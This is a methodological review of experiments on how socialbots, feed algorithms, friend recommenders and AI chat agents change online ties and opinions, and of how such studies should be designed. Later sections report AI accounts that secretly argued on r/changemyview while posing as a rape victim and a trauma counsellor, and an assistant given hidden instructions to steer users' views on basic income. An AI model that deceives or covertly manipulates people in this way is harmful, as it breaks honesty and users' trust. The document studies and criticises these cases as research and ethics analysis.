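Separating the parts of a bot's effect takes far more data. In the five-arm example, the full bot produced 17.8 links per group, and an equally active account that made no introductions produced 17.4. Detecting that difference of 0.4 would take about 1,700 groups, or more than half a million users, in each of the two arms.

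Tossing a coin for each potential introduction, as described earlier, is a far more efficient way to test introductions. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) includes suggested ties among treatments that change the network itself, and notes that not all of them will form, so operators should compare the pairs by intention to treat. They should also limit how many introductions involve the same person, because a thousand introductions spread over a thousand people provide much more information than a thousand that all recommend the same ten.

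## Experiments on feeds and friend recommendations

Nearly everyone on a large social network uses AI systems that rank posts and suggest accounts to follow, while many people never knowingly meet a socialbot. These systems can change far more ties than nine bots could. New links on Twitter, for example, rose by 22 per cent when the site introduced account suggestions. The systems are difficult to test because they have usually been running for years before an experiment begins and continue to affect what people see during it.

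### Turning X's feed algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other showed posts an algorithm picked and ordered, including some from accounts they did not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

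Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. The researchers therefore ran two experiments at once. Among people who started on the chronological feed, they compared those assigned to switch with those assigned to stay, which gives the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among people who started on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning the algorithm off. The table shows both effects in percentage points.

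| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 (P = 0.025) | +0.2 (P = 0.855) |
| Follows any political activist | +2.3 (P = 0.061) | −0.7 (P = 0.335) |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 (P = 0.023) | +0.9 (P = 0.400) |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (P = 0.022) | −1.0 (P = 0.452) |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (P = 0.009) | −0.8 (P = 0.612) |

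Turning the algorithm on made the accounts people followed and their opinions more conservative, but turning it off had no significant effect on either. Neither experiment significantly changed party identification or hostility towards the other party.

### Why turning it off may change nothing

A follow lasts until somebody removes it, so turning off an algorithm doesn't undo the follows it has already caused. Suppose an algorithm can lead each user to 20 accounts they would otherwise never have followed, and users follow half of the remaining ones every seven weeks. A seven-week experiment that turned the algorithm on for new users would find an effect of ten follows per user. After a year, users would already follow nearly all 20 accounts, and another seven weeks would add less than 0.1 follows per user. A seven-week experiment that turned the algorithm off at that point would find only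 this small effect, even though the algorithm had caused nearly 20 follows per user.

The potential outcome Y(a, b) is the ties a user would have at the end of the experiment, where a is 1 if the user had the algorithm before the experiment and b is 1 if the user had it during the experiment.

- turning it on: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)
- turning it off: Y(1,0) − Y(1,1)
- full influence: Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)

If old ties persist, Y(1,0) will be close to Y(1,1), however far both are above Y(0,0). A removal test can show what would happen over the next few weeks if a platform dropped the algorithm, but it can miss most of what the algorithm has already done. To estimate the full influence, researchers would need to assign people at random when they join the platform. Celia Díaz Catalán, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political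 positions* (2026), points out that the X experiment provides no information about newcomers.

The chronological feeds offer some direct evidence that the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, including the one they were not using. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people assigned to turn the algorithm on than for people who had stayed off it (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference before the experiment. The algorithm doesn't pick posts for this feed, so the difference probably came from whom people had followed.

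Persistence may also explain an earlier null result. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that moving Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed during the 2020 US election had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. This removal test left participants with the friends, pages and groups they already had. In a letter to *Science*, Messing notes that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may themselves polarise people's networks. Changing the feed order would not undo any such polarisation.

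### How strong the evidence on follows is

The data included follow lists for only 2,387 participants (48 per cent), and just 556 of them had started on the chronological feed. The researchers collected the lists once, after the final survey, so they could not subtract differences that existed at the start or tell which follows were new.

Another 18 per cent of those who completed the first survey never completed the last one. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (P = 0.077), which could bias the comparison if the switchers who left differed from those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far selective dropout could have moved the estimates and concluded that it did not drive their results. The share of people whose follow lists the researchers had was also similar across the groups. Among those who started on the chronological feed, it was 46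 per cent in one group and 47 per cent in the other. A large imbalance therefore seems unlikely, although the kinds of people who shared their accounts could still have differed between groups.

The interval around the 3.7 points is harder to explain. The reported figures are 8.0 per cent for people who stayed on the chronological feed and 11.7 per cent for those assigned to the algorithm. If each person either follows a conservative account or does not, the standard error for two groups of about 278 is

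√(0.117 × 0.883 / 278 + 0.080 × 0.920 / 278) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points. That would give an interval from about −1.2 to 8.6, which includes zero. The published interval is 0.5 to 7.0. The same formula closely reproduces the published intervals for the yes-or-no survey answers.

The most likely explanation is that the follow figures are average shares, meaning that conservative accounts made up 8.0 per cent of one group's follow lists and 11.7 per cent of the other's. Shares vary less from person to person, and the paper uses them in its other analyses of follows. They would also better fit the chronological feeds, where about 15 per cent of posts were conservative. That would be surprising if only 8 per cent of people followed any conservative account. On this reading, the effect is real, but it concerns the make-up of people's follow lists, not how many people follow at least one conservative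 account.

The asymmetry is less certain for follows than for opinions. If turning the algorithm off reversed the effect of turning it on, the two effects would add up to zero. For follows, they add up to 3.9 points, with a standard error of roughly 2, which is at the edge of statistical significance. For the index that combines all the policy and news questions, they add up to 0.14 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.05, so chance is a much less plausible explanation.

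The two experiments also involved different people. Those who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were older and more educated on average. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but they acknowledge that personality could still explain part of it. A more direct test would take only people who start on the chronological feed and randomly assign them to stay there, use the algorithm for seven weeks and then switch back, or use the algorithm throughout. If follows persist, those who switch back should still follow most of the extra accounts they added while using the algorithm.

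### Correcting for people who used the other feed

The 3.7 points are an intention-to-treat effect, and not everyone used the feed they were assigned. In the final survey, 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Suppose that this was true in each arm and that everyone else used the other feed. Then 85 per cent of people assigned to the algorithm used it, but so did 15 per cent of those assigned to the chronological feed. Actual use differed by 70 points instead of 100, and the estimated effect of using the algorithm is

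3.7 / (0.85 − 0.15) = 3.7 / 0.70 ≈ 5.3 points.

The interval widens by the same factor, to between about 0.7 and 10. The correction therefore gives a larger estimate but no stronger evidence of an effect.

It applies only to compliers, the people who use whichever feed they are assigned, and it requires several assumptions:

- The assignment affected follows only through the feed people used, and not, for example, through the reminders they received.
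- Nobody would have used the algorithm only when told not to.
- People used one feed for the whole period. In reality, someone who complied "most of the time" used both.
- The 85 per cent figure is accurate and applies to people who started on the chronological feed.

The last assumption is questionable because the figure combines all participants. The calculation doesn't require equal compliance in the two arms. If 95 per cent of those told to stay complied and 75 per cent of those told to switch did, the difference in use would still be 75 − 5 = 70 points. But if average compliance among these people was 75 per cent, the difference would be 50 points and the corrected effect would be 7.4. The browser extension recorded 89 per cent compliance among the people who installed it, which would give a corrected effect of 4.7.

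### Links that recommendations lead to later

Zhang and colleagues simulated networks with and without a recommender, then ran a third version in which newcomers could not use recommended links to find friends of friends. The difference between the third version and the one with an unrestricted recommender is the recommender's indirect effect, which comes from later links formed through the recommended ones.

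The networks began with two groups of 50 people, and five newcomers joined at each step. One recommender suggested random friends of friends, and another suggested people with similar traits. Users accepted half of the recommendations they received. The longer either recommender ran, the larger the share of new friend-of-friend links that passed through a recommended link. That share stayed level after the recommendations stopped.

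Recommending friends of friends made people's numbers of connections more equal at first but less equal in the long run. Inequality rose sharply after the recommendations ended, because people who joined later never got the extra connections that earlier members had received. An experiment that stopped measuring when the recommendations ended would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that kept measuring.

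Because the true effect is known in the simulation, it can also be used to test research methods. A before-after comparison made the friend-of-friend recommender appear to have about twice its true effect on clustering (how often a person's contacts are connected to each other). For the similarity recommender, the comparison gave the wrong sign. Randomly giving recommendations to half of the users was more accurate in some cases. But even after a correction for spillover, this method underestimated some effects and overestimated others, and in most settings it became less accurate over time. These results are averages of five runs of a simple model, so the sizes of the errors don't carry over to a real platform. The live-platform experiments described here lasted weeks or a few months, and the simulation results are a reason to track networks for longer.

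### Showing strangers what they have in common

Platforms also choose what to tell users about a suggested person. Sun and Taylor (2019), in *Displaying Things in Common to Encourage Friendship Formation*, tested this choice in an experiment at Facebook, where Taylor worked. Users browsed profile cards of people they were not yet friends with. A user and the person on a card might share a home town, current city, school, employer or liked page, and the software randomly displayed or hid each thing they shared. The experiment covered more than 50 million viewer-profile pairs.

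Comparing pairs with many shared traits to pairs with few would have been misleading, because the number of shared traits and the friendship rate were related in the opposite direction to the effect of displaying those traits. Random assignment removed this confounding by allowing a comparison between pairs who had the same things in common and differed only in whether the viewer was told.

| Increase in friendships from displaying everything shared | One thing in common | Two things in common |
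|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| Pairs without mutual friends | 7.3% | 10.3% |

The effect was not significant for pairs with mutual friends, perhaps because a mutual friend already suggests that two people have something in common. Among pairs without mutual friends, showing a shared home town generally had a larger effect when the viewer seldom came across people from there, which suggests that rare coincidences matter more.

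These are relative increases on a low base, since fewer than one profile view in a thousand led to a friendship. Even at 1,000 friendships per million views, a 7.3 per cent rise would add only 73, which is why the experiment needed so many pairs. The total gain may be smaller than this, because viewers with limited attention may have switched their requests from one stranger to another, which would also appear as a gain in a comparison of pairs.

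### When the algorithm chooses who sees each version

Sun and Taylor decided what to display only after the site had chosen which profiles each viewer would see. If a ranking system makes its choices after the random assignment, it can show different versions to different kinds of people. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, describe this problem, called divergent delivery, in online advertising. When an advertiser compares two advertisements, the platform randomly assigns which people are eligible to see each one. It then shows each advertisement to the eligible people it predicts are most likely to respond, so the people who see one may differ from those who see the other.

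They observed this while testing job advertisements for the city of Detroit on Facebook. Over three weeks, the advertisements reached 96,150 people, half of them women. Women made up 52.2 per cent of the people reached by advertisements about a domestic violence officer and 47.4 per cent of those reached by advertisements about a patrol officer. These gaps are small, but gender was one of the few traits the platform reported, and the groups may have differed more on the traits the algorithm used.

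Braun and Schwartz also show how divergent delivery can reverse a result. In their hypothetical example, an advertisement made of words works better than one made of numbers for both "Poets" and "Quants". But the algorithm shows the numbers mostly to Quants, who respond more than Poets to either version, so the numbers version can appear to work better overall.

| | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
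| Effect on Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Effect on Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of viewers who are Quants | 42% | 74% |
| Average effect on viewers | 20 | 24 |

If Quants made up 57 per cent of the viewers of both, the averages would be 23 for words and 20 for numbers.

Divergent delivery is common in tests that compare advertisements with each other, but not in tests that compare an advertisement with nothing. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 user traits between groups in each of 3,204 tests with a no-advertisement control group. Only 0.16 per cent of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 22 per cent in 181,890 tests that compared advertisements with each other. The control groups stayed balanced because Meta ran the same selection process for everyone, then removed the advertisement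 just before it would have appeared to a control user.

Four of the five researchers worked for Meta, and they argue that divergent delivery is useful to advertisers because it reflects how a campaign would perform in normal use. It is a problem only for someone who wants to isolate the effect of the content. They found no imbalance when the advertisements ran under identical settings that left the algorithm little choice, but only 20 tests by advertisers met that standard, and 17 of those came from a wider two-year search.

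The same problem can affect experiments with AI accounts. Suppose researchers assign users to a bot that makes introductions or to a placebo account that only chats. If the platform shows each account's posts to the people most likely to engage with them, the users who see the bot will differ from those who see the placebo. Braun and Schwartz warn of the same problem with placebo advertisements. Comparing all users by assigned group, whether or not they saw the account's posts, makes the groups comparable again, but the result then combines the effect of the introductions with the effect of the platform's choices. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to randomise the content after the platform has decided who will see a post, which usually requires the platform's cooperation.

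### A control group whose feed changed

Another difficulty of working with a platform is that the company can change the system during the experiment. The 2020 study by Guess and colleagues ran from 24 September to 23 December. Its control group used Facebook's normal algorithmic feed, and the treatment group used the chronological one. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its news feed to limit misinformation about voter fraud.

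These changes were to the ranking algorithm, so they mainly affected the control group, whereas a news event would reach both groups. The comparison was still fair for those three months, but the control group no longer saw Facebook's usual feed.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate how much this mattered. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

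A rough calculation combines the two figures. With the changes in place, the algorithmic feed had 59 per cent as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed. If the changes had cut its share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment and had not affected the chronological feed, the usual algorithm would have had

0.59 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78

times as much, or 22 per cent less. The algorithmic feed would still have come out ahead, but by about half the reported margin. This is only an illustration, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and covered different dates. The fall in views may also partly reflect changes in how much misinformation people were posting around the election.

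The changes matter less for the finding that the chronological feed had no detectable effect on attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that some of the study's other results might not replicate under the usual algorithm, but they did not measure attitudes.

Researchers still disagree about how the collaboration with Meta handled such issues. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agree that companies have too much power over access to data, but reject the claim that the research gave Meta control over how variables were coded. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but that caveat doesn't mention that the system changed during the study.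 According to Bagchi and colleagues, the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

Studies run independently of the platform have this problem too. Gauthier and colleagues note that X could have changed its algorithm during their seven-week experiment without their knowledge. Their browser extension saved posts only at the start and end. If a random sample of participants in both arms saved their feeds every few days, researchers could at least detect a large change and estimate effects separately for the periods before and after it.

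## Measuring persuasion by deployed AI agents

Researchers usually have to ask people questions to find out whether an AI agent changed their minds, because beliefs, unlike follows, don't leave a record that can be collected weeks later without contacting the user. The questions can affect the answers, since someone who fills in a survey about universal basic income every week may start reading about the subject, or become suspicious when a chatbot mentions it.

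If every arm answers the same surveys, the comparison between them is still fair, but the result may apply only to people who know which topic the researchers care about. To check this, researchers can send the early surveys to a random half of each arm and the final survey to everyone. If the agent's effect is about the same in both halves, the early surveys probably did little to change it. Researchers should also compare the share of people in each arm who finish the final survey, because an agent that annoys people may drive away those it failed to persuade.

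Users also decide when to talk to an agent and what to talk about. A socialbot can reply to someone uninvited, but a chatbot usually waits for a question. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore treat persuasion as two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts it. In rough terms,

effect of deploying the agent = share of users who receive its arguments × average effect on those users.

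A survey experiment that pays people to discuss a topic with a chatbot sets the share close to 1, but the share could be much smaller in ordinary use.

Finally, the agent may change during the study, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight.

### AI comments on r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders can give a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them, so the forum keeps a public record of changed minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to reply to posts there without telling anyone.

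The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three arms. In the generic arm, language models received only the post. In the personalised arm, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as inferred by another model from the poster's history. In the community-aligned arm, a model trained on earlier delta-winning comments wrote the reply. The software sorted posts by topic and readability, then randomly assigned each one to an arm.

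| Author of the reply | Share of replies that won a delta | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

Random assignment supports comparisons between the three AI arms. If the arms were about equal in size, personalisation added 1.2 percentage points, with an interval from about −7 to 10, so the experiment provides no real evidence that profiling people helped. The community-aligned replies did about 8 points worse than the generic ones (interval roughly 0.5 to 15), but they also came from a different model, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

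The comparison with humans was not randomised. The human rate of 2.7 per cent is an average over all direct replies from ordinary users, including hasty ones, while a language model chose each AI reply from 16 drafts. The AI also answered only posts that didn't require recent knowledge, usually within about 15 minutes. The researchers report that adjusting for reply time and topic didn't change the result, and that the generic and personalised arms outperformed at least 96 per cent of experienced human commenters. The AI replies therefore probably earned deltas unusually often, though "three to six times" the human rate may exaggerate their advantage over a person who makes a serious effort.

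Deleted posts are another problem. The AI replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded those that were later deleted by the posters or others, which left 478. If unconvinced posters were more likely to delete their posts, this would have inflated the AI's success rate. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, roughly 70 deltas from 1,061 replies would be a rate of 6.6 per cent. This is still more than twice the human rate, which deletions may also have inflated.

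The missing control matters more for measuring influence. A delta attributes a change of mind to one reply, much as a preceding-contact label attributes a tie to one account, but the poster might have changed their mind anyway after reading somebody else's reply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of posters award at least one delta when no AI replies and 35 per cent do when one does, and that the AI wins a delta on 15 per cent of posts. The AI would then have changed only five minds per hundred posts, because the other ten posters would have given their deltas to humans. The Zurich team replied to every eligible post. If they had left a random third without an AI reply and counted deltas awarded to anybody, they could have estimated how many more people changed their minds because of the AI's replies.

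Even then, the result would not have measured the quality of the AI's arguments alone. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) examined 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed an identity or experience in the first person. An AI that can invent a relevant life story for any debate has an advantage over an honest human. Jaidka and Ahmed could not check whether the invented identities won more deltas in one arm than another, because the public archive doesn't label comments by arm or model.

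### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

The largest test of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use had both a control group and participants who had agreed to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks, to get used to it, before the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three arms:

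- a stealth arm, whose assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation
- a control arm with the ordinary assistant
- a single-conversation arm, which used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive chat about basic income inside the final survey

The researchers measured the stealth effect before the final chat by comparing the stealth arm with the other two arms combined. The control arm later had a chat about autumn as a placebo for the persuasive chat.

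| Effect in the direction argued | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-question index, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The one-point change in support is compatible with no effect. The index gives slightly stronger evidence because it passes the preregistered one-sided test. However, its two-sided interval begins almost exactly at zero.

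Few arguments reached users in the stealth arm. Although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of this group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject. Assignment to the stealth arm increased the share of people who saw at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Correcting for compliance, as described for X's feeds, therefore roughly doubles the estimate to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

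So low exposure explains only part of the gap. Passing mentions were also weak, with a median of 54 words about basic income per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. More mentions did not seem to make the assistant more persuasive. Velez and colleagues replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the assistant would find an opening. The third of users with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. This is a better test than grouping people by the number of arguments they actually saw, because the stealth instruction could have affected how people used the assistant.

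Velez and colleagues also measured the 1-point and 21-point effects at different times. They measured the open conversation's effect immediately after it ended, whereas people in the stealth arm might have last seen an argument weeks before they were surveyed. A second survey four weeks later would have shown how much of the 21-point effect lasted, but the researchers cancelled it because the first stealth effect was so small. In their pilot about social media, about 60 per cent of a persuasive chatbot's effect remained after three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded equally fast, it would have fallen to about 13 points after three weeks, still far above the stealth result.

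Everyone in the experiment had an assistant, so the experiment measured only the effect of a secret instruction. It could not show whether months of using an ordinary chatbot change people's views. The instruction also allowed at most one mention per conversation. A company could push harder, but users might notice. Even with this limit, people in the stealth arm rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

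### Real donations and how long they last

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with surveys by measuring what people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant chatted by text with an AI, a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity, or an AI that discussed an unrelated subject.

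Compared with the unrelated conversation, the persuasive AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The ratio of about three to one is imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

The canvassers had to type every message live and could not paste in prepared text, so they might have done better on the street. In a related study of political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the message length and typing speed of expert human debaters. It then did no better than coached debaters, and the average number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to depend largely on how much it can write in the available time. In the donation study,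 an extra group that read the same facts about the charity as plain text would have shown whether the conversation added anything.

About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and could donate again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The effect on political attitudes lasted slightly better. Among people who answered again five to ten months after an AI conversation, it had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. A study that measures only the immediate effect of a conversation can therefore overstate the lasting effect several times over.

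### A bot that may change both beliefs and ties

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) measured both beliefs and follows among 1,265 people, who took part online in sessions of 10 to 28. In each of three rounds, participants rated how far they believed a political statement, saw three other responses and could then revise their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment group, one came from a personalised bot that had been given the correct answer. At the end of each round, participants saw six accounts, including the bot in the treatment group, and had to follow three.

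People with a bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for the control group. A table in the paper swaps the two labels, but the text and stated conclusions match the figures given here. Since the bot replaced one human response, the 0.25-point difference is the effect of seeing an accurate bot instead of one more participant.

The evidence that the bot changed whom people followed is weaker. Proma and colleagues report that 70 per cent of the treatment group followed the bot at least once, and that 54 per cent of those people followed it in all three rounds. People therefore followed the bot in 49 to 60 per cent of rounds, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen three of the six accounts at random.

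They also report that the treatment group followed more accurate humans. They removed the most accurate account from the list each person followed, then averaged the errors of the rest, from 0 for the most accurate answer to 4 for the least. The average was 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group. But whenever someone in the treatment group had followed the bot, the bot was the account removed, which left two ordinary humans. In the control group, the removed account was always the best of three humans, which left the two worst.

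This can create a difference even if the bot has no effect on whom people follow. Suppose human errors are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and everyone follows humans at random. Two ordinary humans would have an average error of 2.0. The two worst of three would average 2.6, because the best of three has an expected error of 0.8 and (3 × 2.0 − 0.8) / 2 = 2.6. With the bot followed in 49 to 60 per cent of rounds, the measure would show a gap of about 0.3 to 0.36, compared with the reported 0.46. The real errors were not spread evenly, so the distortion could be smaller or larger.

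The bot may also have made the other participants more accurate before anyone chose whom to follow. In that case, people in the treatment group would have followed more accurate humans even if they chose at random. A better measure would compare the humans each participant followed with the humans they could have followed, without removing anyone. The existing data may be enough to calculate it.

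The participants' ties lasted only for the session, and they had to follow exactly three accounts, whereas on a live platform they could have followed nobody. The study is good evidence that a well-informed bot can correct beliefs in a small group, but it doesn't show whether such a bot can change a network that people care about.

### A design for one deployed agent

Suppose a platform is about to launch an assistant and wants to know whether it could change users' opinions of a policy. Randomly assigning users to four arms before the launch would distinguish the main possibilities.

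| Arm | What users get |
|---|---|
| Holdout | No assistant |
| Neutral agent | The assistant, with no instruction to persuade |
| Static text | The neutral agent, plus a short article containing the persuasive agent's facts and arguments |
| Persuasive agent | The same assistant, with an instruction to argue for one side |

The difference between the neutral agent and the holdout is the effect of having the assistant at all. Adding the article shows the effect of the information, and the difference between the persuasive agent and the article shows what conversation adds.

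The holdout shows what people would do without this particular assistant, but some of them will use a competitor's chatbot instead. Researchers should ask participants whether they did, since a small effect may mean only that the alternatives are equally persuasive. They should also start the holdout when the assistant launches, because removing a system from people who have used it for years may not undo its earlier influence, as the experiment on X's feeds suggested.

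Timing matters because the article would reach everyone if the platform simply posted it, whereas the persuasive agent makes its case only when there is an opening in the conversation. The same software should therefore detect openings in all three arms that have an assistant. When a user first asks about unemployment, for example, one arm gets an ordinary answer, one gets that answer with the article, and one gets the persuasive reply. Researchers can then also compare only the users who had an opening, as Askari and colleagues could have done with users who tweeted a keyword.

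#### Keeping the agent the same

Velez and colleagues did not edit their persuasive instruction after the treatment began, and they used two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants chose which model to use, so we cannot tell which was more persuasive by comparing their users. When exposure turned out to be low, the researchers added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to the assistant's home page in every arm, which kept the arms comparable. But they chose these features to create openings for the stealth instruction, so the eight-week result applies to an assistant that encouraged more talk about economics than it had at first.

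If a company updates a model partway through, the estimate becomes an average over versions. Suppose the old version moves opinion by 2 points and the new one by 6, and a quarter of users talk only to the new version and the rest only to the old. The study will report 3 points, which is wrong for both versions. A company can avoid this by keeping a fixed version available until the study ends. If it has to update, it should leave a random share of users on the old version for a while so researchers can compare the two over the same days.

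Outsiders who can't control which version of the agent they get should at least record the version's name and the date of every conversation. They can also send the agent the same test questions each week and check whether its answers change. This would detect a large unannounced update but would not remove the update's effect.

#### When and how to measure beliefs

The survey should use several questions about the same belief, because a single yes-or-no answer is much noisier. Velez and colleagues' results imply that a similar study would need about 5,600 respondents with the three-question index, but about 37,000 with the yes-or-no measure, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting effects as large as their stealth estimates.

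Researchers should measure beliefs soon after exposure and again after one and six months. If they survey different random groups at each date, earlier questions can't influence later answers. Surveying the same people each time is more precise, so a large study could use both methods. Where possible, researchers should also record a related action, such as a donation, and save follow lists before and after exposure to see whether ties change along with any change in beliefs.

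#### Random encouragement

Many agents are already open to everyone, so researchers can't withhold them. But researchers can encourage randomly chosen people to use an agent, perhaps with a reminder or a small payment. They then run an intention-to-treat comparison between the people they encouraged and everyone else, whether or not each person used the agent. The compliance correction gives the effect on people who used the agent because of the encouragement.

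Experiments that only encourage people to use an agent need a much larger sample. If encouragement raises use from 30 to 50 per cent, only a fifth of the encouraged group changes its behaviour. The effect on the whole group is then a fifth as large as it would be if everyone used the agent exactly as assigned, so researchers need about 25 times as many people to detect it. With the 51-point difference in exposure that Velez and colleagues achieved, they would need about four times as many, rather than 25.

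The encouragement must also affect beliefs only through use of the agent. A message such as "Ask the assistant about basic income" might lead people to look up the subject elsewhere. The control group could receive a message of the same length on the same subject, offering the same payment for a different task, such as reading an encyclopedia article. The study would then measure the agent's effect relative to that of the article.

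### What platforms and outsiders can run

A platform can run the whole design. It can withhold a new agent, fix the model version, detect openings and record exactly what each user saw, and it can test millions of people at little cost. But the company controls both the product and the evidence about it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that companies' advantages in information and funding could distort the scientific record. An outside team could reduce this risk by registering the analysis in advance and carrying out the random assignment itself.

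Researchers without a company's help can build their own assistant, as Velez and colleagues did, or their own chat platform, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. They can also encourage people to use a public agent, or run a labelled bot where a site allows it. Oda and colleagues, for instance, had ethical approval for their Reddit awards experiment and collected the data through Reddit's service for developers. But outsiders can't create a true holdout from a public product, and they rarely learn when a company changes it.

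Platforms can also end researchers' access without warning. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts and data access of a team at New York University. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2022) describes this incident as one reason for its founding. In the United States, the digital rights organisation CDT (2025) has argued for giving independent researchers access that protects users' privacy. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Such data would help with matching and detecting updates, but a randomised test also requires control over who gets the agent.

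### Consent and labelling

The Zurich researchers argued that telling users about the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces a statement in which they acknowledged breaking the community's rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They had read every comment before posting, and forum users had asked for arguments against their own views. The university called the insights important and the risks minimal, though it gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

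The moderators objected that nobody had asked them and that the accounts had manipulated members. Some accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the university's ethics board had advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer said the company had not known about the experiment and was preparing legal demands. The researchers later decided not to publish their results, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

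A post from the Petrie-Flom Center (2015) makes a serious general argument for some experiments without consent. It points out that companies constantly impose untested changes on everybody, and argues that testing a change on a random group first can be more ethical. This argument works well when a company withholds an assistant from some users, if it was going to launch the assistant anyway. It is much weaker for the Zurich experiment, because without the researchers nobody would have met the invented trauma survivors.

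Individual consent would not address every harm. If members of a debate forum begin to doubt that they are talking to people, this also harms members who never interacted with a bot. Jaidka and Ahmed therefore suggest consulting communities as well as individuals. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, condemn the Zurich experiment but defend transparent experiments in principle.

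Asking for consent can make a study's findings harder to generalize. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more cautious. They invited 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand, who may not be typical of the public. Still, their study shows that researchers can test covert persuasion without deceiving people about whether they are in an experiment. Participants can consent to the possibility that some assistants will try to influence them without being told which ones or on what subject.

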